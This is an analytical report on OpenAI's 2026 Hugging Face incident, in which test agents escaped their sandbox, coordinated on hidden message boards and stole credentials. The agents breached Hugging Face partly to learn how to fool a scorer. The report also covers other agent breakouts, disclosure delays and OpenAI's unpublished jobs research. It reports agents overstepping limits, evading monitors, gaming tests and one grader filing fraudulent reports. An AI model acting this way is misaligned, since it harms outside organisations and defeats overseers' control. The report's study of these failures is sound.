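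OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They probably expected to see hacking during a hacking test, which is roughly what California alleges in its complaint. A hacking alert is weak evidence of a problem when the company has asked thousands of agents to hack. But each agent's task in ExploitGym is to attack one particular program, not the company's network, and the responders had enough information to see the difference. Judging their decision fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled that month and how many had been harmless.

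Stopping that test would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests that began in July, and they escaped from a rebuilt store through a different flaw. The more serious mistake was probably that the responders' discovery was not passed on. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident apparently did not know that the message board existed.

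OpenAI gives the 27 June alert one paragraph. It leaves the alert out of the table of key events at the end of the technical report and out of the 16-step timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day as the report. Both timelines also leave out the internal team's observations in May. Someone who read only the timelines would think that nobody had noticed the agents until July.

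### The restart on 7 July

The agents' activity knocked out the store late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised permanent account and scripts that let agents run commands on the system. This was clearly not a normal part of the test, and OpenAI opened a security incident.

The responders then competently fixed a software problem, closing the holes they had found and building a new store. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. JFrog is the only outside organisation OpenAI is known to have alerted to any of this before the attack.

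Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board, but it could not change what the internal research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet. On 8 July its agents found another way to leave messages in the new store.

Someone who knew only about the flaw could reasonably have concluded that it was safe to continue, but knowing what happened in May as well would have led them to expect the agents to look for another way out. On 6 July, there was a further hint when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed these attempts before the tests resumed.

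METR reports that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July and that its researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents. It is not publicly known who approved the restart. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run METR examined had started.

### How OpenAI discovered the attack

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had exposed online, and shared them on the message board. The next day agents uploaded data that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to broad control of several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were.

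OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had stolen the same credentials. OpenAI made the connection because the agents had also attacked its own systems, and it might otherwise have taken much longer.

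In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the observations in May, the June alert or the takeover of the software store. The public learned about the takeover two weeks later from the Black Hat talk, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It did not learn what staff had noticed until 26 August.

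OpenAI may not have worked out what happened in May by 21 July, since its investigation had just begun. That is a weaker excuse for leaving out the takeover, because the company had opened a security incident about it 16 days earlier.

### Why the knowledge did not reach the people in charge

Three groups at OpenAI each saw part of the problem. The May team saw messages and internet access, the June on-call staff saw messages and movement between machines, and the July responders saw a compromised server. OpenAI says its leaders missed the significance of the messages, which is believable because large organisations often fail to pass information between teams. But the June on-call staff were doing the same kind of work as the July responders, and OpenAI has not explained why a finding from the June incident was missing from the July one.

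Part of the problem was classifying the event. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer who finds a compromised server looks for the flaw and repairs it, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, would ask why the model tried to get out and whether it will try again. In early July, OpenAI seems to have treated the agents only as a security problem.

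OpenAI also ran these tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, the kind of monitoring that would have helped most. This software checks the reasoning that models write out as they work for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The Decoder, citing a Reuters report based on four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures, says that the company often runs several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

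The agents' reasoning would have been easy to recognise as a problem. One wrote that using a leaked login to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but perhaps a bit optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this same incident.

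OpenAI is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart, which suggests that it lacked such rules before. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued after a genuine alert. If the new rule had applied to that alert, responders would have had to pause the test.

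In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which means only that one was possible. In its blog post of the same day, OpenAI writes that they "should have", thereby admitting that it fell short. I would give more weight to the blog post, because companies rarely overstate their own failures.

### The employees' emails

On 29 September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. The article, which DT Next republished, describes emails in which they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures.

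The article also reports that employees had for months raised concerns about testing, and had asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They say managers dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognises "a need to move faster" on security. The article quotes no denial that the emails exist.

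The Times says it viewed the messages, so it is fairly well established that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the accounts of anonymous employees. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. This makes it more useful to see the full emails, though it gives little reason to think the newspaper invented them.

These emails are the clearest staff warning known in this case. The employees told senior people that a safeguard was inadequate, and OpenAI later admitted that the same kind of safeguard was missing during the attack. The article says executives ignored the alarm, but by its own account they replied and prioritized the schedule. That may be worse for OpenAI, since it suggests they understood the request and chose the schedule over it.

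The emails may have been about other tests, though. The executives were talking about models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack, although it did plan to release GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same tests. The article also doesn't give exact dates for the emails. If the employees wrote them in April, they were pointing out a general weakness, but by June they may have known that agents had already reached the internet.

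Marcus (2026) expects the Times's headline to be the first exhibit in any lawsuit over the attack. The title of his own article, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, is accurate if it means that employees had warned OpenAI about its monitoring. The published parts of the emails don't show that they predicted agents would break into another company, but OpenAI could still find the warnings hard to explain after the attack.

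### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. Around 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers that OpenAI had first said they were trying to steal. According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have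 passed by submitting the answers they had.

It would have been very hard to predict this motive. It was much easier to predict that impossible tasks would lead to trouble, because they already had in May. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot solve 30 to 40% of its tasks in the intended way. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

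(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found, when it reviewed its records, that the problem had grown during training. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Some agents were rewarded for tasks they had completed by cheating, which made such behaviour more likely. Plotting these trends in June would have given OpenAI a decent basis for a risk forecast, but nobody seems to have done so until after the attack.

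OpenAI set the investigation period to begin on 26 June, but almost everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. They saw one earlier transcript, from 26 June, in which the first agent known to have gained control of the store also came across a message board, which independently confirms that the board existed then. METR adds in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. This suggests that the tendency was fairly widely known by August, but not that those researchers knew about it in May.

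The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free access to its models, which they value at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The main findings are probably reliable, because the investigators also checked excerpts by hand and OpenAI's account agrees with much of what they found.

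The agents were told to use one particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI did not publish the exact wording of these instructions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't judge whether a clearer instruction would have kept the agents to their task.

### Was the attack predicted?

No document published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI predicted an attack on another company, though the industry knew of the general danger that agents could escape their test environments. In April, Anthropic described how an early version of its Mythos model escaped an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then took further steps that nobody had asked for, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The Decoder's *After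 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by the time METR made its first proposals after the attack, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

The narrower claim that OpenAI's staff had already seen smaller versions of the attack is much better supported, and OpenAI's own account backs most of it. By 6 July, different employees had seen agents pass messages between tests, reach the internet without permission and take over a server. Agents had also used strangers' Hugging Face logins, although no one at OpenAI seems to have noticed at the time. As far as anyone has shown, the July attack was new only in that the agents got into another company's servers and hundreds of them worked together.

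OpenAI's best defence is that the agents escaped in July through a flaw that nobody knew about, so the company could not have fixed it beforehand. But agents had found another unknown flaw in the same program only 12 days earlier, so it was plausible that they would find one more. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until it had a second barrier between the agents and the internet, or at least someone watching what they did.

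To do this, OpenAI only had to expect that agents which had escaped once would try again, not that they would attack Hugging Face. The company as a whole had enough information to expect that by 7 July, but it is still unknown whether any one person had enough. The ticket from 27 June and the messages about the restart would probably show who had been told what.

If the team that noticed the internet access in May had investigated, it might well have found the stolen logins. OpenAI could then have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the attack.

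## When developers told the public about agents that broke out in 2026

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack two days after an internal alert led it to investigate. Other incidents in 2026, in which agents went where their developers had not intended, took months to become public. Part of the delay came from companies failing to notice what their agents had done, which suggests poor monitoring, and part came from companies that noticed but chose to say nothing.

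| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the company learned | When it told those affected | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Disputed: June, or some weeks before September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | Unknown, probably after 10 September | Apparently Australia's prime minister |
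| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | Unknown | 12–16 October | OpenAI |
| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Rogue agents (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 August | Meta |
| Gemini incidents (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown; Google confirmed them |

For several dates only the month is public, so some of the delays are ranges:

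| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | 66–95 days, if OpenAI learned in June |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | Probably at least 10 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 67–96 days | Unknown | 12–45 days |
| Anthropic's breaches | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |

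Anthropic took longer to notice its earliest breach than OpenAI took to notice the Medicare portal incident, but Anthropic then published within a week. Google's incidents became public three to five months after they happened, and it is unclear how long Google was unaware of them during that time.

Meta's case is the hardest to judge because it depends on when the company learned of the problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported the company's admission one day after Meta launched Muse Code, a competitor to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. If Meta knew about the problem on launch day, its first customers lacked information they would have wanted, but if it found out the next day, it deserves credit for disclosing the problem so quickly.

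### The German wiki

From May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, to trade tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE, so thousands of new posts were easy to notice. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups and told each other where to find them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

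Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. About half of the usernames referred to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. This evidence was circumstantial, because anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Azure servers. But OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, the day after Reuters reported it.

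Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the wiki. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses came to the site. In a letter to Altman, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) writes that the researchers' work suggests OpenAI knew by June and cut off the agents' access. Two people told Reuters only that the company had known for some weeks before September.

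Both accounts could be true if an engineer dealt with the agents in June and senior people heard about it in August. The visits are good evidence that someone at OpenAI looked at the wiki, but they don't show who that person told. OpenAI's account of the message board in its software store had the same gap between what a team knew and what its leaders knew.

Four other people told Reuters that attempts to widen OpenAI's internal review had met resistance, some of it from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had obstructed the investigation. Nolan reports that unnamed employees also said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial about its lawyers does not cover that claim.

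Outside researchers soon found more incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents that collected other people's exposed API keys (passcodes that let software use an online service) and used them to retrieve crime statistics from an FBI site. The data was public, and the researchers stress that the agents did not hack a private FBI database. Agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their queries and one person's key in a log that anyone could read.

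OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, which may help explain why it missed so much. Software that detects sandbox escapes will not flag an agent that has permission to be online but misuses a website. The researchers could find only agents that left traces on public pages.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking past cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates and explains what went wrong.

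In each test, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data and continued the attack after recognising the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

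Anthropic calls its review proactive, which slightly overstates its initiative given what prompted the review. The search found all three cases in about a day, so the company could probably have caught the April breach months earlier if it had looked. It concedes that reading the logs in real time would have helped. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, so the long delay was due to poor monitoring rather than a lack of candour.

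The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic. A victim that does detect an intrusion may still not know which developer's agent is responsible, as Hugging Face found in July.

### Incidents that OpenAI found in old records

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for Australian statistics gained access to public and non-public files on a Medicare reporting portal. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence that it accessed patient records. According to Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*, OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman and criticised OpenAI for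 taking almost three months to inform the authorities.

By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page. Most had happened in May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task. In another, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

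In the hospital case, the model had written down doubts about whether its actions were ethical. A second AI model graded its work but did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, and marked some of the answers correct.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It said its own review had found the activity, which involved public information and no break-in. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) adds that Transluce, an AI research lab, had brought some details to OpenAI's attention. Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site.

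An automated alert led OpenAI to the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, though only after they had attacked OpenAI's own systems. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* therefore goes too far in claiming that automated detection had not caught a single breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic. For the wiki, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's breaches, discovery depended on someone deciding to search.

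### Publishing a category of risk or an actual case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, the day before Reuters reported on the wiki. OpenAI said in its launch material that Astra still sometimes tries to evade human oversight. The Next Web argues that OpenAI was disclosing a type of risk while withholding an instance of it that it knew about.

"Sometimes tries to evade oversight" could describe a model that leaves an awkward step out of its notes, or thousands of posts in which agents teach each other to avoid detection. Readers of the launch material could not tell which was closer to the truth. Describing the wiki would have given them an example with a date, a place and consequences.

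Within a week of OpenAI's general admission, Blumenthal was using the company's own statements about Astra to ask why it had released the model, so The Next Web is unfair to say that the admission did OpenAI no harm. A general admission can also be more useful to customers than a report of an old incident, because it concerns the model they are about to use. If OpenAI had published only the wiki episode, which involved earlier models, people might have assumed that the problem had been fixed in Astra.

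But publishing a specific case lets other people act. With such a report, the wiki's moderator could have contacted OpenAI in June instead of deleting pages one by one. Anthropic had described an escape by an early Mythos model in April, so it already knew in general terms that agents could escape from tests, but it began its large review only after OpenAI published a specific case. This is the best evidence in these cases that disclosure by one developer can uncover harm at another.

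Instances can mislead too, because a dramatic case says little about how often such things happen. Anthropic dealt with this well by publishing the total number of runs it had reviewed. Six runs led to the three breaches, a rate of one in about 23,500:

141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501

The true rate may be higher. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment, published on 9 September, covers four incidents, so the July announcement was not a complete count.

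### The reasons for waiting

Developers can protect victims by leaving out names and technical details, so protecting victims is a weak reason to withhold a whole incident. Anthropic published its three cases without identifying the organisations, one of which it had not yet been able to contact, and held back most of the transcripts to protect those organisations. OpenAI described the hospital download without naming the government website. The agents' posts on the wiki had been public all along.

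Developers also need time to fix flaws before potential attackers learn of them. This could justify waiting to publicize the Medicare incident, but it is also a reason to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, as early as possible, because only that agency could change the portal's security. OpenAI may have needed a few days to work out what the agent had accessed, but if it learned of the incident in early August, it took more than five weeks to tell the Australians.

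Anyone could edit the wiki, and OpenAI had given the agents web access, so there was no secret software flaw to fix before publication. If OpenAI did cut off the agents in June, it had made the most urgent fix more than two months before Reuters published.

A third reason is that an investigation may be incomplete, so an early account can miss what is found later. In July Anthropic described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had also identified reckless pursuit of tasks and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. The July post therefore made the models look somewhat better than the later findings did, but it warned the victims and other developers six weeks sooner. Anthropic had also said in July that it would correct the post if the facts changed.

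OpenAI defended its handling of the wiki episode differently. It said the episode did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face attack because the two were unrelated, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* agrees that the episode does not fit neatly into the reporting categories of the EU code that OpenAI signed.

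The lack of a standard can explain why OpenAI did not volunteer the information, but not why it declined to answer when asked. Representative Pat Ryan says he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that it refused to tell them. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had considered the episode serious enough to report to a regulator while keeping it from the public.

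### Faster reports and a large backlog

OpenAI's framework of 16 September partly responded to this criticism. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette*, the company acknowledged that it had handled earlier cases inconsistently, saving some for longer reports and putting others in system cards. Under the framework, it can publish a case before it has a full explanation or a fix. Disagreements about disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group and then, if necessary, to the company's leaders, so OpenAI still makes the final decision.

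OpenAI has since disclosed new incidents faster. On 6 October an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and OpenAI published the case on its page within ten days. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI offered a possible cause but said it was uncertain. The framework promised this kind of early disclosure.

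Neither case is known to have harmed an outside organisation, though, so both were relatively easy to publish. A better test would be how quickly OpenAI discloses another case like the Medicare one, where it has to identify and notify a victim. It would also help if every report gave the date OpenAI learned of the event, so that outsiders could tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

The number of undisclosed incidents may be very large. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Axios's unnamed sources said most were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. That number is not directly comparable to the 19 cases on OpenAI's page, because a single report can cover many events, and one of OpenAI's first six reports covered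 27 episodes.

Outsiders were still finding incidents in the autumn. On 20 October, agents run by a research company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch AI noticed the activity, and the press reported it 27 days later, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Google did not run the experiment, so the delay does not show how quickly Google discloses its own incidents.

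In late November Reuters reported on more than 24 internal posts in which Meta employees described unprompted actions by Muse, the company's AI agent. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded them to answer a private message on Signal, although they had not given it access to other apps. *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that a Meta spokesman called the cases "isolated incidents" and attributed several of them to hallucinations. Meta's staff had recorded the problem and shared it internally, but the public learned of it from Reuters. The dates of the posts would show whether Meta had these complaints before it offered Muse to the public.

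## The dispute over OpenAI's unpublished research on jobs

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as eliminating jobs. Nobody has traced a particular harm to this reluctance or identified a finished paper that OpenAI withheld. It also isn't clear that a prediction existed, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI confirmed what its staff had seen.

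### What WIRED reported

Four sources told WIRED that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team out of frustration with the company's attitude to publishing (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025).

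Some retellings made this sound worse. Landymore wrote that Cunningham had accused the team of acting like a propaganda arm, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports him saying that the team was "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm. The difference in wording matters because researchers can feel pressure to promote their employer and still publish honest work.

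Cunningham was well placed to notice such pressure. He had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff profile at METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack. An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI also told WIRED anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and then its AGI Readiness team, had made a milder complaint a year earlier. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications that it had become hard to publish on every topic important to him. He was describing a general problem with reviews and did not say that OpenAI had blocked a paper about jobs. He also credits the teams he led with starting the company's external red-teaming. Fortune reported that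 OpenAI was disbanding AGI Readiness, which included a group of economic researchers.

OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, now oversees the economic research. He reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who used to handle damage control for President Bill Clinton. OpenAI publishes its reports on jobs in the "Global Affairs" section of its website. The reporting line doesn't show that Lehane changed or blocked any particular result, though an economist in this position might understandably feel like part of a lobbying operation.

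Research can turn into advocacy without anyone falsifying it. For example, Nextgov's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) reports that Chatterji cited a study of ChatGPT use when he said in October 2025, a month after Cunningham left, that the technology was complementing workers. The study found that people mainly use ChatGPT to find information, get guidance and write, but this doesn't show how many people employers hire. If ChatGPT helps an analyst write reports in half the time, it is complementing that analyst, but the employer may decide not to hire a second one.

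### OpenAI's replies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message soon after Cunningham left. WIRED saw the message, so there is better evidence for it than for most of the story. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was not just a research institution. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it is "expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore reports that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research.

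A company should try to fix the problems it can, but if OpenAI waits for a solution before it publishes, it will withhold research on the hardest problems longest. Waiting also makes less sense for job losses than for software flaws, because an early forecast of job losses mostly gives workers, colleges and governments more time to prepare. Many of the solutions, such as retraining and unemployment benefits, would have to come from outside OpenAI.

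OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research. Its spokesman Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024, and that the team studies possible disruptions as well as benefits. Even if this is all true, it doesn't answer the main allegation, because a growing team can publish more papers and still leave out the most negative findings.

### What is known about the missing research

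A second report made the allegation more specific. In spring 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times that anonymous sources said Lehane had killed or sidelined five research projects. *AI Politics 13*, by the social scientist Saunders, lists them. Sun based her essay on more than 50 interviews, according to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but Saunders notes that the claim about Lehane was the only one in the essay that rested on anonymous sources.

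| | WIRED (December 2025) | The New York Times (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Did a study exist? | No particular study identified | Five projects, at unknown stages |
| Subject | Negative economic effects, such as job losses | AI's environmental impact; the gender gap in ChatGPT use; the urban-rural gap in its use; its influence on users' career decisions; long-run economic forecasts |
| Results | Unknown | Unknown |
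| Fate | OpenAI allegedly reluctant to publish | Allegedly killed or sidelined |

The long-run forecasts come closest to a risk prediction about jobs. Nobody has published a title, draft or number from them, so they may have been reassuring.

Lehane spoke to Sun on the record and did not deny that OpenAI had given some research a lower priority. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. Sun's sources went further, saying OpenAI's rule was to release nothing about a problem "until we have a solution for it". Kwon's message of the previous year was similar, which makes the sources more believable on this point.

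### Suppressing a study or never starting it

A company that suppresses a finished study is withholding a result it knows. If the study predicted a harm, the prediction is in writing, and the company may later have to hand it over in legal discovery. A company can also turn down a proposal before there is any result to hide, perhaps because it has too few researchers, or because it suspects the answer would be embarrassing and prefers not to know. Many cases fall in between, such as a project that managers stop when the early results look bad.

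Saunders's article shows how easily research that was never started can be confused with research that was dropped or withheld. He writes that OpenAI "chose not to study" whether ChatGPT's career advice is making things worse for young workers, and that it started a study of the gender gap and then dropped it. He also thinks Sun's reporting suggests that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and withheld them. But the phrase "killed or sidelined" could describe any of these cases, and doesn't show that anyone finished a forecast. Saunders concedes that long-run forecasting of such a new technology may be premature, which would be a legitimate reason to stop.

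Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company withheld unwelcome studies or never started them, because the published record looks the same. For example, suppose that five of ten possible studies would give reassuring results and five would give worrying ones. One company might complete all ten but publish only the five reassuring studies and one worrying one. Another might guess which results would be unwelcome and start only those same six. Both would publish the same six studies, but the first company would have four more worrying studies in its files and the second would have none.

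The proposals, the emails rejecting them and the drafts would distinguish the two companies, but OpenAI has not published any such records. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* explains which topics its economics team considers important, including layoffs and the distribution of economic power, and says the team is too small to answer everything. It does not explain who approves a paper for publication or how often they refuse.

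### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about jobs

OpenAI has sometimes published uncomfortable estimates of AI's effect on work. In March 2023, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated that language models could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of American workers. By late 2025, the company was promoting a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI wrote about the risks to jobs again in April 2026, four months after WIRED's story. Its *The AI jobs transition framework* covers more than 900 occupations and concludes that 18% of American jobs face a relatively higher risk of automation in the short term. That is about 27 million jobs, based on the total of 148 million in OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). The publication of this finding shows that OpenAI did not suppress all bad news about jobs.

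OpenAI stresses that an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, or lower prices may increase demand. If AI lets programmers write twice as much code, companies need half as many programmers for each program, so the number of programming jobs holds steady only if customers want twice as many programs. Chatterji said in Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) that as coding gets easier, people write more code and may demand more of it.

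The press mostly took the report as good news. Kollmeyer described OpenAI's economists as pushing back at gloomier forecasts and wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk. Axios reported that AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in the highest-risk occupations, but that workers were using it for less than a quarter of that. The gap could mean that employers are adopting AI slowly, which gives workers time to adapt, or that most of the disruption is still to come.

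OpenAI has kept publishing since then. In June, OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* extended the framework to the European Union. In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) examined workers' use of AI for tasks outside their usual roles. Both titles sound positive, although the research partly concerns which jobs might disappear. OpenAI (2026) also launched a programme in June to support outside economists. This could address much of the criticism if those economists are free to publish results that OpenAI dislikes.

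Anthropic has been much more willing than OpenAI to alarm people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in an interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20%. He had no published model to support the prediction, but he gave numbers and dates, so anyone can check it.

Anthropic's economists have since published a model. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI takes over a growing share of "cognitive" work, and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs in other occupations. The model does not predict how fast AI will improve. It calculates what would happen to the economy by 2030 under different assumptions:

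| Scenario | Economic output | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Adds less than half a percentage point to growth | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | Output rises by 8% | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
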